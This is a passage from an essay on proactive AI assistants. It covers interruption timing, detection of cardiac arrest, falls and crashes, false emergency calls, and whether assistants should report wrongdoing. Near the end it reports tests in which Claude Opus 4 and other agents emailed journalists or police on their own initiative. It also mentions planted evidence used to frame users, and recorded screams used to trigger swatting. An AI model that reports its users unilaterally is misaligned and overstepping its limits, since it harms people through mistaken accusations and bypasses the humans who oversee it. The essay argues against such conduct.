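If the glasses interrupt immediately, they announce the meeting's new time over the caller's voice. The user may lose track of the conversation, and gains nothing from hearing about tomorrow's meeting half an hour sooner. Interrupting would be worthwhile if the meeting were about to start, or if the user were agreeing to something else at the new time, but the assistant would have to listen to the call to detect the second case.

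Under negotiation, the assistant plays a soft tone or shows a short line of text at the edge of the laptop screen, and the user checks it when the conversation allows. The line should stay until the user dismisses it, because McFarlane's players often left puzzles undone when they could put them off. If the user is sharing the screen on a video call, a tone would be better because everyone else on the call would see the line.

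A mediating assistant waits until the call ends, which software can detect without listening to the conversation, and then says, "Tomorrow's ten o'clock has moved to nine." But the call might run past the meeting. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) describe bounded deferral, in which a device looks for a good moment but delivers the message before a deadline even if it doesn't find one.

A scheduled assistant includes the change in a nine o'clock summary of the calendar. That is fine for tomorrow's meeting and useless for tonight's.

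Mediation with a deadline seems the best default here. If the meeting is tomorrow, the assistant can wait for the call to end. If it is at 7:45, the assistant could show a message on the screen at about 7:20 and speak up at 7:30 if the user is still on the phone and hasn't seen it.

### Glasses that model working memory

Few wearables have used the psychology of interruption as directly as the system in Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMemAssist*. It estimates what is in the wearer's working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Every second, prototype glasses send images and sound to a laptop, which recognises objects and transcribes speech. The software keeps up to seven recent items and groups them into at most four episodes, such as "setting up a dinner table with guests". A language model then proposes something helpful to say, and the software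 gives it a score:

$$U = 0.6\,I + 0.4\,R - (C_D + C_I)$$

Here $I$ is the message's importance and $R$ is its relevance to the current episodes, both from 0 to 1. $C_D$ is the value of whatever the message would push out of memory. $C_I$ estimates interference, which is high if the message is spoken and differs in meaning from other speech the wearer has just heard. The system speaks at once if $U$ is above 0.75, discards the message if $U$ is 0 or less, and otherwise keeps it and recalculates $U$ later.

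With these weights, a message irrelevant to the current task can't score above 0.6, so the system could never deliver it immediately, however important it was. The researchers acknowledge that urgent messages may have to override the model.

The interference term also rests on the disputed assumption that similar information is less disruptive because people can combine it with what they already have in mind. Gillie and Broadbent found weak evidence that interruptions resembling the main task disrupt it more, and some theories of memory predict the same. The researchers reply that those theories are about memorising and recalling, while their users are receiving help with a physical task. That may be right, but they haven't tested the interference term separately.

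Twelve research engineers and scientists used the system for tabletop tasks such as packing for a trip, while an experimenter made distracting remarks. In other sessions, a language model instructed to avoid needless interruptions decided when to speak.

| | ProMemAssist | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 130 immediately, 31 deferred | 332 |
| Positive responses | 32 (24.6%) | 31 (9.3%) |
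| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.32 | 3.14 |
| How interruptive the help felt (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 5.18 |

The percentages treat the 130 immediate messages as ProMemAssist's total. Both systems got almost the same number of positive responses, so ProMemAssist's advantage was making far fewer unwanted remarks. This improvement could come from better selection as much as from better timing. Participants' ratings of timing and interruption didn't differ significantly between the systems. Frustration was the only survey measure with a significant difference (p = 0.043), and with about ten measures, one such result could easily arise by chance.

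### Choosing the form from gaze, hands and noise

A message can also disrupt less if it takes a form that suits what the user is doing. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sensible Agent*, describe a Google prototype for augmented-reality headsets that chooses the form in four steps:

1. A model examines an image from the headset's camera to determine what the user is doing and whether their hands are free, while a sound classifier estimates the noise level.
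2. A language model uses this description to choose a suggestion and present it as a list of options, a yes-or-no question or just an icon. It also chooses between sound, a visual display and both.
3. Software turns on the suitable ways to reply. It disables voice replies in a noisy public place, for example, and gaze when there is nothing to look at.
4. The user nods, gestures, looks at an option or says a word, and the system gives its full answer.

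The language model follows examples based on a survey in which 40 people described the help they would want in everyday situations. They preferred lists in unfamiliar places, yes-or-no questions when rushed, and icons around other people. The same person often wanted different forms of help for the same activity, so a single setting for "cooking" or "shopping" wouldn't have satisfied them.

Ten Google employees then compared the Sensible Agent prototype with a voice assistant that waited for spoken questions. They rated mental demand at 21.1 out of 100 with Sensible Agent and 65.0 with the voice assistant. They also preferred Sensible Agent, by 6.0 to 3.8 out of 7. However, each exchange took 28.5 seconds with Sensible Agent, compared with 16.4 with the voice assistant, because users had to respond to a suggestion before getting an answer. In *Sensible Agent*, Google's own summary of the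 work, Du and Lee (2025) interpret the strong preference as a sign that the delay was acceptable.

This comparison can't show how much the choice of form helped. Users had to think of a question for the voice assistant but not for Sensible Agent, so mental demand might have dropped just as much if every suggestion had appeared in the same form. A fairer test would keep the suggestions the same and vary only the form. The study also didn't test timing, because participants tapped the headset when they were ready and an experimenter then triggered the system.

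The participants' behaviour is better evidence that form matters. Six switched to head movements or speech when holding things such as a dumbbell or ingredients. Gaze, which the prototype estimated from the direction of the head, worked less well. Five people said it interfered with reading, so they looked away to avoid choosing something by accident. One participant spent three seconds working out what an icon meant.

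Many of these options need a display, which Google's new glasses lack. In the kitchen, the assistant would have to choose among speech, a tone and the laptop screen. Speech suits a user who has wet hands and is watching a pan, but it is the worst choice during a call.

### When waiting makes help useless

Waiting for a good moment to interrupt can do more harm than interrupting at a bad one. ProMemAssist illustrates its system with a story in which a man leaves a wine bottle near the edge of a table and goes to count the eggs in the fridge. The system waits until he returns to warn him, so that it doesn't disturb his counting. In the story the bottle is still standing, but if someone had knocked it over in the meantime, the warning would have come too late to save the carpet.

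*The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems* (Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues, 2025) describes the right time to interrupt as a window between a person's thought and their action. An assistant that speaks too early is more likely to misread what the person intends, while help that comes too late is less effective. The paper reports no experiment to measure the window, but it describes a prototype, Mirai, that nudges its wearer towards better habits. Mirai's instructions suggest intervening when the user hasn't spoken for a while and nobody else is talking, which might not happen during a long social event such as a dinner party.

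A simple model shows how long an assistant should wait. Suppose a message is worth $V$ now and its value falls steadily to zero at a deadline $D$. Interrupting now does harm $C_1$, and interrupting at the next breakpoint, after a delay $w$, does the smaller harm $C_2$. Waiting is better if

$$V\,\frac{w}{D} < C_1 - C_2$$

If $V$ is 0.6, $C_1$ is 0.3 and $C_2$ is 0.1, the assistant should wait for up to a third of the time available. If a meeting starts in half an hour, it can wait up to ten minutes. If the user is about to add salt to a pan for the second time, the assistant may have six seconds in total, so it can wait up to two, which is barely long enough for someone to finish a sentence.

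The objection is therefore right about help that is useful only very briefly, but most messages lose little value in a few minutes. A message's value also doesn't always fall steadily. News of a 7:45 meeting is worth nearly as much at 7:20 as at 7:00, and almost nothing at 8:00. The assistant can hold such a message until shortly before the user has to act, but it needs to know when that is, and misjudging the deadline can do more harm than misjudging the user's mood. It shouldn't wait for a call to end before warning the user of a danger such as fire.

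### What a timing model has to sense

An assistant usually has to observe more to time its remarks well. The notification system that Horvitz and colleagues built used the user's calendar, location, device use and head position, as well as the sound in the room. From these it estimated which of about 15 states of attention the user was in, such as "high-focus solo activity". ProMemAssist transcribes the conversation around the wearer, so it might process a friend's account of a diagnosis just to judge whether it is a good time for a minor reminder. It also sometimes attributed the experimenter's actions to the wearer.

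An assistant could also use body sensors to judge when to interrupt. *ProMemAssist* cites a system that used heart activity, breathing and movement to predict with over 74% accuracy whether people were available. But these sensors are extra hardware, and they collect health data. A record of someone's concentration is also sensitive, particularly if an employer could use it to see who was working hard and when.

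Users shouldn't have to accept extensive monitoring to get better-timed interruptions. In the office study by Fogarty and colleagues, the best single predictor of interruptibility was whether anyone was talking, and a small model on the device can detect speech without transcribing it. A phone can already detect when a call starts and ends, and a laptop can detect when its user sends an email. An assistant could begin with these signals and ask to use a camera or a transcript only if the user finds that its interruptions still come at bad moments. That permission should cover only timing, so the assistant couldn't keep what people said once it had decided whether to speak.

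## Emergencies and evidence of wrongdoing

An assistant can hold back news of a moved meeting, but not news of a fire. Danger also raises the question of whether the assistant should involve anyone besides the user. It could respond in three ways:

- warn the user, for example that a pan is smoking
- help a person in danger, for example by calling an ambulance for someone who has collapsed
- report someone to an authority, for example by telling the police that a neighbour has hit his partner

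Warning a user, calling for emergency help and reporting wrongdoing each need a separate justification, because they require different evidence and their mistakes harm different people. A user who is warned about a pan on the stove can look at it and ignore the assistant if it is wrong. Calling an ambulance sends strangers to someone's door and takes a crew away from other patients, so it needs better evidence and, wherever possible, advance permission. It doesn't require evidence that anyone is at fault, because a person lying on the floor needs the same help whether they tripped or someone pushed them.

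Reporting wrongdoing means accusing someone, so it needs evidence of who did what and whether they had an innocent reason. A mistaken report harms someone who usually isn't there to correct it. Reporting also often lacks the urgency that justifies calling an ambulance. Evidence of last month's fraud, for example, will still exist tomorrow, when a person can decide what to do about it.

### Warning about a danger in view

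OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to interject if live video shows something that could soon injure or kill the user, such as unstable scaffolding overhead. In unclear cases, it should wait for a stronger signal. In one example, which is almost the same as kitchen input (d), the assistant should say nothing when a user steps away from a lit stove but speak once dark smoke rises from the pan.

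That rule is reasonable for a video call whose camera stays pointed at the stove. It works badly for glasses, because they leave the room with the user and won't see the smoke. A user who wants reminders about pans should therefore be able to ask for earlier ones, as in the scope record for the kitchen.

The same part of the Model Spec covers a user who is frightened by a stranger outside the house. The assistant should advise calling the emergency services, but OpenAI labels it "overstepping" if the assistant contacts the police itself. That user is awake and holding a device, so they can make the call, unlike someone whose heart has stopped.

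### Detecting a cardiac arrest

In about half of cardiac arrests, the person gasps in a distinctive way called agonal breathing. Chan, Rea and colleagues tested whether a smart speaker or phone could recognise it in a bedroom (*Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices*, 2019). They took 236 clips of agonal breathing from recordings of American emergency calls, and used sleep recordings and household noise as counterexamples. Their classifier recognised 97.2% of the agonal clips and rejected 99.5% of the others.

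The classifier makes a new decision every 2.5 seconds, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. On 164 hours of home sleep recordings, it raised 515, or about three an hour. The researchers then required further gasps at the slow rate typical of agonal breathing. Requiring two gasps cut the false alarms to about three in total, and requiring three removed them all. But 164 hours is only about 20 nights, and a system that raised one false alarm a month could easily go that long without one. The 97.2% was also measured on single clips, so it doesn't show what share of arrests the complete system would catch. Chan and colleagues wanted the device to process audio locally, store nothing, and sound an alarm that people could cancel before it called anyone.

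Google has since put a similar idea into a watch, which measures the pulse instead of listening for its absence. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe how it works:

1. The watch looks for a sudden large drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still.
2. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped.
3. Extra lights and sensors check for a weak pulse that the first sensor may have missed.
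4. The watch vibrates and asks whether the wearer is all right. A tap or a deliberate arm movement ends the process.
5. If nothing happens, it adds a loud sound and a countdown. After 35 seconds without a response, it tries to call the emergency services.

According to Google, an automated message then tells the operator where the wearer is and that the watch found no pulse and got no response. In one of the validation studies, wearers cleared 15 of the 16 check-ins. The hundreds of people who wore the watch in daily life had one unintended emergency call in about 21.7 years of combined use. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a consumer smartwatch*, the full paper in *Nature*, reports that the watch detected 67% of simulated cardiac arrests, in which researchers cut off the blood supply to the arm.

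The potential benefit is large because few people survive a cardiac arrest that nobody sees. In the Seattle area, 20% survive when someone witnesses the arrest and 4% when nobody does. Suppose a million people wear the watch and 500 of them have an unwitnessed arrest in a year, which is roughly the North American rate. The watch would detect about 335 of these arrests. If its calls improved survival as much as having a witness does, about 54 more people would survive. The watch would also make about 46,000 unintended calls, or more than 800 for each life saved.

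That seems worth accepting, since American emergency lines handle about 240 million calls a year. But a watch can't start chest compressions as a witness can, so 54 is probably too high. The rate of unintended calls is also very uncertain, because one call in 21.7 years is compatible with a true rate as high as one every four years.

### Falls, crashes and false calls

Watches and phones also try to detect falls and car crashes, and Apple turns Crash Detection on by default. A Cincinnati man credits an Apple Watch with saving his life after he collapsed at home (Miller, 2026). Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out* describes a driver whose car rolled down a Welsh mountainside and burst into flames just after she got out. Her iPhone had already alerted the emergency services. The article also describes a false alarm in which police officers searched for an 81-year-old woman because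 her mobility scooter had jolted the phone in her bag.

Such stories don't establish how many lives these devices save, but the false calls are easier to count. Early in 2023, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 automated calls in ten days, many from the phones and watches of skiers who had fallen, according to MacRumors' *Apple responds to false Crash Detection report* (2023). KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports 15 to 20 a day in nearby Pitkin County. At one English music festival, smartwatches registered energetic dancing as crashes and triggered more than 700 calls, according to Highways News' *VESOS highlights emergency false alarm identification solutions*.

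The most useful national figures on false alarms come from eCall, a system in newer cars that calls for help after a crash or when someone presses a button. About two thirds of British eCall alerts in 2024 were false alarms, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). About three quarters of the button presses were false alarms, compared with a third of the automatic alerts. *Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025) explains that an alert counts as false if the operator didn't connect it to an emergency service, so the total could include real emergencies in which nobody could speak.

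Reed also reviews estimates that eCall could prevent 2% to 10% of road deaths, depending on the country. The estimate for Britain was 3%, or about 70 lives a year. Most of these projections were published a decade or more before cars had to have eCall.

Fall alarms show a similar pattern. Researchers can't safely make frail people fall to test a detector, so Brew, Faux and Blanchard (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls*, used 22 healthy adults who fell on purpose. Records from real use are more informative. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* reports on 216 clients of a Czech monitoring centre, who set off 4,409 alarms, mostly by pressing a button. Only 16.6% of the alarms needed a response, and 55.3% were set off by accident. The centre's staff dealt with the rest, which is a good reason to have a trained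 person between a home device and the emergency services.

Without that filter, false calls can weaken the response to real ones. *George Dillion* (Charles, 2024), an English coroner's report, describes a crash in which a 19-year-old driver's iPhone automatically called the police and gave an accurate location. The operator heard nothing, and a return call went to voicemail. The police were still trying to find out whose phone it was 17 minutes later, and two minutes after that a member of the public rang. The driver's injuries were unsurvivable, so the delay didn't cause his death. But the inquest heard that false alarms from phones and watches were common, and in another crash a fast response might save the driver.

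ITIF's *In 2026 one third emergency calls made by smart devices* (2026) reports a November 2025 forecast that smart devices would trigger a third of all emergency calls in 2026.

### Is there a duty to intervene?

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. A similar argument applies to an assistant that hears someone in trouble:

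1. The assistant perceives that someone is in serious danger.
2. It can help at little cost.
3. Nobody else will help in time.
4. Whoever can prevent serious harm under those conditions ought to do so.
5. So the assistant ought to intervene.

People who doubt that software can have duties can apply the fourth premise to the company that designs it.

This argument applies well to the Pixel Watch. The wearer is still, has no detectable pulse and doesn't respond. Calling has little downside, and if the wearer is alone, nobody else will call. The argument applies much less well to kitchen input (g), the shouting and the thud from next door.

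Singer's passer-by can see the drowning child, but the assistant has only heard a sound, which could mean that someone is hurt or that someone dropped a suitcase during an argument. The first premise is true only if it is limited to the claim that the assistant has evidence of danger, so the conclusion must depend on how strong that evidence is. Weak evidence can justify mentioning the sound to the user without justifying a call to the police.

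Shouting and thuds may also come from a television drama, a video game or amateur actors. An assistant can check whether its own household's television is on, but not the one next door. If assistants call emergency services automatically, a malicious person could bring armed police to a home by playing recorded screams outside a window. This would be a new version of swatting, in which a hoaxer reports a fake emergency at someone else's home.

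The second premise looks weaker for a manufacturer, whose rule applies to millions of homes, than for a neighbour deciding whether to report one thud. Suppose speakers in ten million homes each hear shouting and a thud twice a year, and someone is hurt in one case out of 100. If every speaker called the police, they would make 20 million calls a year, 19.8 million of them needless. Calling might still seem justified if we considered each home alone, because an injury matters so much more than a wasted visit. But the harm of each needless call grows with the number of calls, because dispatchers who receive millions of them will take each one less seriously.

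One faulty rule can quickly do a lot of damage. In 2023, emergency centres around the world received millions of silent calls, according to the European Emergency Number Association's article *The False Call Mystery* (2023). British police blamed an update to Android's emergency shortcut.

As for the third premise, the user is at home and may have heard the thud too, as may other neighbours, but that doesn't mean any of them will act. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, 85% of people who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem, but it can easily ask its user whether they will. An assistant known to call for help automatically might make things worse if neighbours came to rely on it and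 stopped calling for help themselves.

The argument therefore supports speaking to the user in (g), and making a call if the user is unresponsive and agreed to one in advance. It doesn't support reporting, because its premises are all about danger, not guilt.

### When an abuser controls the device

The claim that help has little downside is most doubtful when the danger comes from someone in the home. In 2018 Freed and colleagues published a study with 89 participants on how abusers use technology against their partners. Many abusers needed no technical skill, because they were already logged in to the victim's device or account and used its ordinary menus. An abuser with similar access to an ambient assistant might be able to read the history, receive the alerts and choose the emergency contact.

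If the assistant hears an abuser threaten someone and announces that it is calling for help, the abuser learns that it heard the threat and may unplug it, attack the victim or persuade the police that nothing happened. The assistant could quietly message the emergency contact instead, but that contact may be the abuser.

Even a call that reaches the right people can do harm. In a 2020 study, Lippy and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 American survivors of partner abuse. Laws that require professionals to report abuse had discouraged more than a third of them from seeking help, and most of those whose cases led to a report said it had made things worse. Doctors and counsellors are better judges of these situations than a smart speaker, so if their reports often do harm, there is little reason to expect a speaker's reports to do better.

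Doing nothing can also be fatal, particularly for a victim who can't reach a phone. So an assistant should call for help when anyone in the room clearly asks, even if they don't own the account or it doesn't recognise their voice. It could also let each adult privately set a phrase that starts a silent call, and keep those calls, and any searches for helplines, out of any history that other people can open. In Britain, someone who rings 999 from a mobile and can't speak can press 55 to show that the call is genuine, and a device could do the same for them.

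These features leave the decision with the person in danger, who knows best what the abuser will do next, but they don't help someone who is unconscious. For an adult who wants protection in that situation, a pulse check by a wearable device is a better basis for an emergency call than an interpretation of a quarrel picked up by a microphone.

### Should an assistant report wrongdoing?

An assistant may also come across evidence against its own user. Suppose the spreadsheet in (e) is an expense claim, and the laptop agent notices that three receipts have the same number. The user could be committing fraud, but they could also have pasted a row twice or be an auditor testing whether the sheet catches duplicates. The agent can point out the duplicates and refuse to help disguise them. Whether it should ever tell the employer is a separate question.

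OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids models from adopting the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company keeps such goals out of its models because, if they decided which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a vast scale.

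But a user's words can still reach the police. OpenAI automatically monitors its services for breaches of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The two policies are consistent because people at the company make the decision and can answer for it. Applying the second policy to a device that listens all day would require sending some of what happens in people's homes to the company's reviewers. The monitoring is also designed to detect misuse by customers, so it isn't suited to something like a thud from next door.

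Human reviewers can report innocent people and fail to report dangerous ones. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's systems flagged the photos. Google closed his account and reported him, and kept the account closed even after the police found that he had committed no crime. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. The following February, that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian politicians criticised the company for not alerting the police.

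Anthropic's position is less absolute in principle than OpenAI's, but similar in practice. Askell and colleagues write in Claude's constitution that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation could be acceptable once Claude has exhausted its other options. For now, they want Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because its judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. They admit that this may fall short of what an exemplary professional would do. Claude can still raise concerns, refuse to take part, or use a reporting channel opened to it by someone with the authority to do so. Claude should also direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if a company building on Claude instructs otherwise.

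The case for allowing more than this draws on what the law expects of some professionals. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who has reason to think a patient will attack someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Defenders of AI reporting can argue that an assistant with equally good evidence shouldn't do less, and that some victims, such as small children, have no other witness. This argument is strong for clear and imminent threats but much weaker for a suspicious expense claim. It also assumes that the assistant can judge threats about as well as a therapist who has known the patient for months.

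Experiments suggest that AI agents don't report wrongdoing consistently. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes email journalists or law enforcement in tests that gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, suitable tools and instructions to act boldly. Agrawal and colleagues later staged misconduct for a range of AI agents to discover, and found that the rate of reporting differed widely between model families. The rate rose when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had a more complicated task or more obvious alternatives to reporting. A person's chance of facing an investigation shouldn't depend on how a developer worded a prompt.

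Critics also worry that anyone able to put a document in front of the assistant could try to frame its user with planted evidence. A reporting system built for one crime can also be extended to others. In 2021 Apple planned to check photos for known images of child abuse as iPhones uploaded them, with human review before any report. Opponents warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

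Many people seem wary of devices that pass information on. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans thought it unacceptable for makers of smart speakers to share customers' recordings with the police to help with investigations, while 25% thought it acceptable. People may object even when the purpose is to help the user: 45% thought it unacceptable for social media companies to look for signs of depression so they could offer users counselling, while 27% thought it acceptable. Neither question described someone in immediate danger, and opinions may have changed since. Still, the results give little reason to assume that buyers would consent to a speaker that reports them.

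For now, a home assistant shouldn't report anyone on its own initiative. It can help a user who wants to make a report by finding the right authority or writing down what happened while the memory is fresh. The case for letting assistants make reports themselves would be stronger if models could reliably recognise real threats and if an agency checked their reports before anyone acted on them.

### The thud next door

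For kitchen input (g), the assistant should move through four steps and go no further than its evidence and permissions allow.

1. **Tell the user.** The assistant needs only a reasonably clear sound from outside the home and some sign that the user may have missed it, such as headphones. It should describe the sound without interpreting it: "There was shouting next door, and then a thud." It should speak through the glasses, so that the friend doesn't hear a stranger's private business and nobody next door hears the speaker through the wall.
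2. **Offer to call.** This needs something more, such as a cry of pain, a second thud or obvious alarm on the user's part. The user may know that the neighbours are moving furniture, or that one of them is afraid of the other. If abuse seems possible, the assistant should suggest calling from another room, and not suggest going round to confront anyone.
3. **Message a contact approved in advance.** This is for when the evidence is as strong as in the second step and the user doesn't answer. The user must have named the contact for this kind of event. A building's night porter would be suitable, but a member of the neighbouring household would not, because the assistant can't tell who is dangerous. The message should say what the assistant heard and when, with no recording and no guess about who is to blame.
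4. **Call the emergency services.** Without the user's answer, this needs a standing permission for such calls and direct evidence of danger, such as someone next door repeatedly shouting for an ambulance, or a smoke alarm along with cries for help. The assistant should tell the operator that the call is automated, and stay on the line if it can answer questions.

The shouting and thud alone justify only the first step. If the user says "leave it", the assistant should drop the matter unless it hears something new and more serious.

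The assistant may have to skip steps when there is less time. If someone next door screams that the building is on fire, it should warn the user and, in the same sentence, offer to call for help. If the thud comes from the user's own hallway, the glasses detect a fall, and the user doesn't move or answer two loud check-ins, an assistant with permission to call for help should ring the emergency services within about a minute. It can message the user's chosen contact while it waits for an answer.
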